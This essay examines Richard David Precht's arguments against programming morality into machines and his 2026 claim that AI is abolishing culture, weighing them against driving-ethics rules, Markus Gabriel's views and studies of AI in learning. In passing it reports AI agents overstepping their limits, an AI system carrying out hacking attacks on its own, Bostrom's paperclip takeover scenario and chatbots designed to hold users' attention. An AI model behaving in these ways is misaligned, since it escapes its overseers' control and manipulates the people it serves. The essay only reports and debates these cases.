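RSM's *The Morality of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a student's account of an interview Precht gave to the technology magazine *t3n*, explains why he thinks nobody can program morality into a machine. People react with strong emotions when they make moral decisions, and machines have no emotions. A programmed machine also lacks freedom, and Precht calls a judgement moral only if the person making it believes they decided freely. UKLitAg adds that the values behind such judgements are irrational and therefore unpredictable, so nobody could write them as code. According to Wiener Online's *Andrej Zwitter KI Ethik* (2026),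 the Klagenfurt philosopher Andrej Zwitter also considers it impossible to program morality into a machine, because ethics grows out of the body and its vulnerability.

Even if they are right that no machine can be a moral agent, that does not justify a ban, because there is no need to forbid something impossible. A machine can also prevent deaths without being a moral agent, as a speed limiter does. Strong feelings are also an unreliable guide. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a website called the Moral Machine, where visitors chose whom a self-driving car should hit. In Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?*, an expert commenting on the results warns that moral intuitions are not ethical principles. People have to test their intuitions against principles, because prejudices, for instance about the position of women, influence intuitions.

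Precht's argument about a humane society is better. A prisoner who asks a parole board for release can try to persuade its members, and they have to look at him when they refuse. They may feel ashamed later if they were wrong. A computer that scores his risk of reoffending can't be persuaded, look at him or feel ashamed, even if it makes fewer errors. European data protection law is partly in line with Precht's view, since it gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them.

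But his ban covers every machine, including many that nobody would describe as judging people. Misselhorn (2018), in *Programmierte Moral*, gives everyday examples, such as how often and how insistently a care system should remind an old woman to drink or take her medicine, and when it should call her relatives or a doctor if she hasn't moved for some time. More frequent reminders protect her health better but intrude more on her independence. A manufacturer that refuses to think about this must still set an interval. The computer scientist Raúl Rojas told the Bundestag in 2017 that the ethics of a machine is always the ethics of its programmer. Precht could agree, since this means that the machine has no morality of its own. But it also means that a ban would not remove moral choices from software, because programmers would still make them without admitting it.

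The problem has grown since 2020, because AI agents now act on their own for long periods. In *Moral für Maschinen*, Springer notes that such agents tend to overstep their limits and asks how people can get them to follow ethical norms. Precht's ban, taken literally, would prohibit attempts to do this.

### The unavoidable crash

Precht, as RSM reports, thinks no law could ever permit an AI that sets one life off against another, because the German constitution declares human dignity inviolable. A self-driving car that could not brake in time, for example, could not be allowed to weigh the lives of two pedestrians on the road ahead against that of one person on the pavement. He has a strong precedent in a 2006 ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that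 the state would have treated the innocent passengers as mere objects.

Germany has nevertheless chosen to regulate such programming. Its rules go back to *Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren* (2017), a report by the Ethik-Kommission, a group of experts appointed by the transport minister. The commission strictly forbids any distinction by age, sex or physical or mental condition in an unavoidable accident. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though it says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be defensible. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, commission member Christoph Lütge discusses a car that must hit either a child or an older person, under the headline that programmers should not decide who lives and who dies. In 2021 parliament added the ban on weighing lives by personal features to road traffic law.

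Precht and the commission agree that the car must not take into account who the three pedestrians are. The commission also shares part of his reasoning, since it holds that genuine dilemmas depend too much on the actual situation for anyone to program a response that is beyond ethical doubt. They differ over whether the car may consider how many people would be hurt. A program that minimises injuries would send it onto the pavement. Its defenders can say that this doesn't sacrifice anybody in particular, because nobody knows in advance where they will be standing and the program lowers the risk for all. That is a good argument for most people, but it is weaker for those who usually walk alone, because the program would protect groups at their expense.

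Precht's view requires that a self-driving car not count the people it might hit, but the car must still do something. Engineers could program it always to brake and stay in its lane. The car would then make no judgement about people, which may be all Precht wants, but the engineers would have made a moral decision, knowing that two pedestrians will sometimes die where one might have. By Precht's own standard, their decision would even be better than a human driver's. A driver has half a second and jerks the wheel in panic, which is neither free nor considered, whereas engineers have months to argue about the decision and can feel its weight.

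Programming these decisions in advance has its own danger. bidt's *Ethical decisions of autonomous vehicles* points out that similarly programmed cars repeat the same decision throughout the traffic system, so "automated morality" spreads much faster than any driver's habits. A prejudice in the software therefore affects a whole fleet rather than a single crash, which is a reason for strict public rules about what the software may consider. The German rule sets such limits and keeps the most convincing part of Precht's proposal, that no machine should sort people by their worth. His wider ban would also stop cars from making decisions they need to make in order to drive, such as how much room to leave a cyclist when a lorry is coming the other way.

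### Gabriel's case for moral machines

Markus Gabriel, a philosopher in Bonn and, like Precht, a bestselling author, wants nearly the opposite. Gabriel (2026) argues in an extract from his book *Ethische Intelligenz* (Ethical Intelligence) that people can and should develop AI systems that improve them morally, and he calls for an ethics that can be translated into software. Jelinek notes in *Can AI Scale Ethics?* that Gabriel has changed his mind on this.

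Gabriel's argument begins from much the same premise as Precht's, that ethics starts with feelings, because people must learn to express what they feel before they can decide which impulses to follow and which to restrain. They do this mainly through language. When a couple quarrel about who takes out the rubbish, they are also telling each other how they feel. Language models have learned from enormous amounts of such talk and find patterns in it that the speakers don't notice. Millions of people already ask them for advice about relationships. Gabriel concludes that AI is turning into an emotional intelligence that can help people understand and govern themselves. He grants that it takes no part in touch, glances or bodily sensation, but thinks it can simulate the way people mirror one another's emotions.

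Precht's objection that machines have no feelings doesn't refute this. A novel has no feelings either, yet it can help readers learn to see a situation through someone else's eyes. Whether an adviser needs feelings depends on its purpose. A man who asks a chatbot why his sister is angry with him still has to feel remorse and apologize himself. Precht's objection is much stronger against machines that make decisions, and Gabriel may be moving toward letting them do so. In *„Kant war ein Schwachkopf“* (Kant Was an Imbecile), Bos reports from a debate at the phil.Cologne festival in June 2026 that Gabriel wants to leave moral questions to AI.

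Gabriel exaggerates what the systems know. He writes that they know us better than all psychotherapists, pastors, neuroscientists and social scientists put together, but gives no test that would show it. Even if they did, that would not make them good, since a confidence trickster also knows people's feelings. Gabriel himself describes how chatbots follow every answer with another offer so that users don't turn away. He hopes that ethical business models will solve this, supported by a European centre for ethical AI that would invest in suitable companies. But an adviser that teaches people to restrain their impulses must sometimes tell them to close the chat and talk to their sister, and a company that earns money from their attention loses revenue whenever they do.

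## Why does he now say that AI is abolishing culture?

In 2020 Precht feared that people would measure themselves by what machines do well. Six years later he fears that they will stop using their minds because machines do so much for them. In *Auserzählt? Wie Künstliche Intelligenz die Kultur abschafft* (How Artificial Intelligence Abolishes Culture), a 144-page essay published in October 2026, he asks what remains of culture if AI is both faster and more creative than people. In his scenario, people no longer find fulfilment through the life of the mind. Art and education have given way to "Sofortness", the instant delivery of whatever anyone asks for, and AI replaces storytelling, understanding and even being human.

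Precht has since taken the argument to a wide audience. Sichrovsky (2026) interviewed him for the Austrian magazine News in *Richard David Precht über KI*, under a headline in which he predicts that we will become completely stupid. Sichrovsky writes that some people call Precht a pop star of philosophy, while his stubbornness outrages others. Six days earlier, Precht accepted an arts award in Passau and used the evening to warn about children's curiosity (*Philosoph Precht*, News.at, 2026).

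Precht calls the process *Entgeistigung*. *Geist* means mind, intellect or spirit, and *ent-* marks removal, so the word describes the loss of mental life when machines do people's thinking and creating. Precht compares this with dementia. A well-read woman who develops dementia still has her books on the shelf, but she can no longer do anything with them. A society could likewise keep all its libraries and have more information than ever while its members lose the ability to understand it. The German psychiatrist Manfred Spitzer warned of "digital dementia" about fifteen years ago, and Precht thinks it has since worsened into a cultural dementia. He says that people are forgetting how to read and understand, and that democracy is losing important foundations.

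Research does not support Spitzer's warning, taken literally, that screens cause dementia. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) pooled 57 studies of more than 400,000 adults, with an average age of almost 69, and found that those who used digital technology had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment. This may simply be because healthy people find computers easier to use.

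Precht instead means that people with healthy brains lose abilities they don't use. His comparison makes this loss sound more final than it is, because someone who has forgotten French can learn it again. The decline in reading also began before ChatGPT appeared, though AI may speed it up. In the international PISA tests, the average reading score of German fifteen-year-olds fell from 498 points in 2018 to 480 in 2022, and pupils took the second test months before ChatGPT's release.

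### How easy answers could do harm

Precht told Sichrovsky that people will very probably forget how to think if information is always one click away and a machine takes over the thinking. He says people have always dreamed of getting an immediate answer to every question. He calls this dream an intellectual *Schlaraffenland*, after the land of plenty in German folklore, whose inhabitants end up doing nothing but gorging themselves and deteriorating.

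Precht expects curiosity to fade when getting answers takes no effort. He said in Passau that people are curious because many questions have no answers, and that curiosity leads them deeper into a subject. Children now get instant answers, he argues, so they have little reason to stay with a question, and they come to mistake receiving information for understanding it. He thinks understanding grows when people talk things over and consult different sources, and that this process could mature only as long as answers were not always at hand.

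Eventually the skills lose their point. Children no longer need to read music to compose, or learn to paint to have a picture. They only need to read well enough to follow the AI's answers. Techniques that people developed over thousands of years become "Knopfdruckzeug" (push-button stuff), which Precht calls a total devaluation.

His account of curiosity is too simple. The psychologist George Loewenstein argued in 1994 that people become curious when they notice a gap in what they know, and that they need some knowledge to notice it. A girl who learns that an octopus has three hearts will probably want to know why. Answers can therefore make people more curious. An instant answer does remove the time in which she might have guessed, and Kornell, Hays and Bjork found in experiments published in 2009 that people remember an answer better if they have first tried and failed to produce it themselves.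 But a teacher or a chatbot can give her that time by asking her to guess first.

The worry about false understanding goes back to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which King Thamus objects that writing will make pupils forgetful and let them seem wise without being so. Writing turned out to help thought far more than it harmed it, which is a reason to be wary of such alarms. But readers still have to work through a text themselves, whereas a chatbot will do that for them.

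The American bandmaster John Philip Sousa made the push-button argument about the gramophone in 1906, predicting that amateurs would stop practising once machines could play for them. He was partly right, since few families now gather round a piano in the evening. Yet in a survey the German Music Information Centre published in 2021, about a fifth of people in Germany sang or played an instrument in their free time, even though almost all of them could hear a better performance at the push of a button.

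### Map reading and mental arithmetic

Precht supports his prediction with two skills that he says people have already lost, map reading and mental arithmetic. There is some evidence for the first. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had relied more on satellite navigation had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. When they retested 13 of the drivers three years later, the heaviest users had declined the most. Thirteen people is a tiny sample, but the heavy users said they had not started out with a poor sense of direction, so satellite navigation may well have been the cause.

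Arithmetic fits his argument less well. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators* (Ellington, 2003) combined 54 studies and found that calculators did not hinder pupils' mathematical skills, even when pupils were tested without them. This may be because schools usually teach children to calculate by hand as well.

Even if both skills had vanished, Precht could not infer that judgement will vanish too. A driver with satellite navigation still decides where to go, and a shopper with a calculator still decides whether a coat is worth the money. He could answer that AI differs from these devices, because a chatbot will also suggest where to go and whether to buy the coat. Earlier devices replaced particular skills, but none offered a substitute for judgement in general. This difference makes his conclusion possible, but how likely it is depends on how using such systems changes people's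 abilities.

### What happens when students use AI

*Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, 2026) reports that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. This gives some support to Precht's claim that effort matters, but much less to the idea that AI always removes it.

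An experiment at a Turkish high school compared the two uses directly. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned the classes of nearly a thousand pupils to three groups, which practised the same mathematics problems in four sessions. One group had only its books and notes, and another also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT. The third had a tutor built on the same model but instructed to give hints that teachers had helped prepare and not to reveal the solution.

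During practice, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than the group with books, and the tutor group 127% higher. All the pupils then took an exam without any help. The tutor group did about as well as the group with books, but the chatbot group scored 17% lower. The chatbot group didn't realise it had learned less, which is very close to what Precht calls the illusion of understanding. The model, GPT-4, often got the problems wrong, and pupils who use today's more reliable models have even less reason to check the answers.

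But the same experiment counts against blaming AI itself, because giving the same model different instructions removed almost all of the harm. In another trial, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025), 194 physics students at Harvard learned one topic in a good class built around group problem-solving and another at home with a carefully designed AI tutor. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time.

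Harvard students are unusually motivated, and the researchers tested them straight after the lesson. Both experiments were also far too short to test Precht's most worrying claim, that children who grow up with AI will lose their curiosity for good. Testing that would require following children with and without access to AI for years, which gets harder as more of them use it.

### Humboldt instead of AI lessons

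Precht wants to rebuild schools on the model of Wilhelm von Humboldt, who reformed Prussian education in the early nineteenth century. Humboldt thought of *Bildung* (education) as something people do with themselves and through which they mature. Precht contrasts this with *Ausbildung*, or training for a job, in which he sees little sense when AI is taking over routine mental work and even replacing photographers, simultaneous interpreters and web designers. Schools once passed on knowledge that children could not get at home, but now they can find it on any phone. He therefore wants the education ministers of all German-speaking countries to meet and redesign schools to teach understanding, preserve children's curiosity and train their judgement.

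This remedy is older than the problem. In *Anna, die Schule und der liebe Gott* (Anna, School and the Good Lord), Precht (2013) had already accused the education system of betraying children. He complained that schools cram pupils with material they will hardly need and train them to be boring conformists, although only what they learn with curiosity becomes important to them. If schools were already destroying curiosity in 2013, a lack of it today is poor evidence against AI, though Precht can say that AI has made an old failure impossible to ignore.

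Judgement also depends on some of the material he would like to cut. A pupil who knows nothing about the French Revolution can't tell whether a chatbot's account of it is one-sided. Easy access to answers is therefore a reason to learn more facts, at least enough to notice when an answer looks wrong.

When Sichrovsky asked about compulsory AI lessons in Austria, Precht dismissed them as "illusorischer Quatsch" (illusory nonsense). He said it takes less than an hour to tell children that they could become too dependent on AI to think for themselves. Meanwhile, pupils hide phones in the school toilets to consult AI during exams, and they let it do their homework.

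He is right that a warning doesn't take long, but learning to ask for a hint instead of the solution, and to check the reply, takes practice. The Turkish results suggest that the difference between a hint and a solution matters a great deal. In the description of his 2020 essay, Precht says that responsible use of a new tool always requires knowledge of its limits, which would be a good first lesson. Temptation would be a better objection. A tired pupil with an essay due in the morning may know that hints are better and still ask for the whole essay. Supervised writing in class would help her more than another lesson about AI.

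In *Interview mit Markus Gabriel*, Markus Gabriel told Frank again in December 2026 that he hopes AI can improve people morally. The experiments with tutors make this hope plausible for chatbots that ask questions and make users give reasons. A chatbot that only gives a verdict would be more like the one that harmed the Turkish pupils.

### A debate about ghosts?

Precht told Sichrovsky that he thinks it realistic that AI will take away certain foundations of social life, but he considers the fear of AI turning evil a "Gespensterdebatte", a debate about ghosts. Express' *Enormes Gefahrenpotenzial* reports on a podcast from July 2026 in which he saw an "enormous" potential for danger, by which he mainly meant the rapid loss of culture. He said people would become incredibly rich in information without connecting any experience with it. He stressed that he had no "Terminator fantasies" about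 an evil AI enslaving humanity.

In 2020 Precht had called it deeply improbable that machines would threaten human existence in the coming decades, and added that if the economy carried on as before, they would have little left to destroy. Bostrom feared that an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly make themselves far more intelligent than people, could set the whole world on fire. Precht replied that the world could burn without hostile AI, and that many more obvious fires would decide humanity's fate first. His complaint that Bostrom ignores social and ecological problems is a fair point about priorities, but it has no bearing on how likely AI is to cause a disaster.

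Bostrom's argument also works without an evil machine. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagines an AI whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It would use up everything people need to live, without any ill will towards them. The podcast's host, Markus Feldenkirchen, raised a much milder but real case that didn't require ill will either, in which an OpenAI system had carried out hacking attacks on its own.

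Precht comes close to this worry himself when he says in the same podcast that we don't know exactly how AI learns and may one day be unable to control it. If he believes this, only the evil robot is a ghost, and the danger of losing control deserves serious discussion. He also watches the rush to build AI weapons with "utmost horror" and wants the world to outlaw them like nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, though he expects this to happen only after an accident. The nuclear example is discouraging, because no state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty that bans them.

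Precht thinks the heads of AI companies now warn about their own technology for financial reasons. He told Sichrovsky that some 2.6 trillion goes into AI every year, and that if progress is too fast, investments become obsolete the day a new system appears, and the bubble bursts. That may well worry executives, but it can't explain Bostrom's warning, which was published years before the boom.

### If meaning never lay in performance

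The new book does not fit well with the old one. In 2020 Precht insisted that people are not inferior computers, and that happiness and meaning lie in how we use technology, not in technology itself. If so, a machine that composes better music should not make composing pointless. In chess, the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and an ordinary phone can now beat any grandmaster. Yet the website Chess.com passed 200 million members in 2025, because people enjoy finding the moves themselves. Precht needs to explain why AI would do more harm to painting, or to thinking in general, than it has done to chess.

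The two books fit together best if meaning depends on abilities that decay when people don't use them. Precht doesn't state this argument himself, but it can be reconstructed from his claims. In 2020 he wrote that people tell their lives as stories to give them meaning. To do that they need words, memory and some patience with experiences that don't fit the story, and they develop these by reading, writing and talking. In 2026 he said that people forget how to do what machines do for them. A machine that told stories better than people do would not make human storytelling worthless, but it would make the practice unnecessary, and people might lose an ability they need for their own lives.

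Even experts seem to lose abilities in this way. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied examinations at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they later did without it. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

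It is less obvious why people would stop practising something that gives their lives meaning, when chess players have not. One likely reason is that people often don't start for the meaning. Pupils write essays for grades and interpreters train for a job, and some then discover that they love it. If AI can write the essay and do the interpreting, fewer people will start, and fewer will get far enough to discover that they love it. Better machines can then make people's lives less meaningful, even though the meaning never came from how well they performed. Chess largely avoided this because most players never expected to earn anything from it, and tournaments ban computer help.

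If this is right, Precht's subtitle claims too much. Whether people keep practising depends on what schools require, what employers pay for and what people choose to do in their free time, so it still depends on how people use the technology, as he said in 2020. But culture also needs an audience, and his fear is harder to answer on that point. A woman can go on writing novels because she loves it, but if each of her neighbours reads only stories that a machine has written for that one reader, they will have no book in common to talk about.
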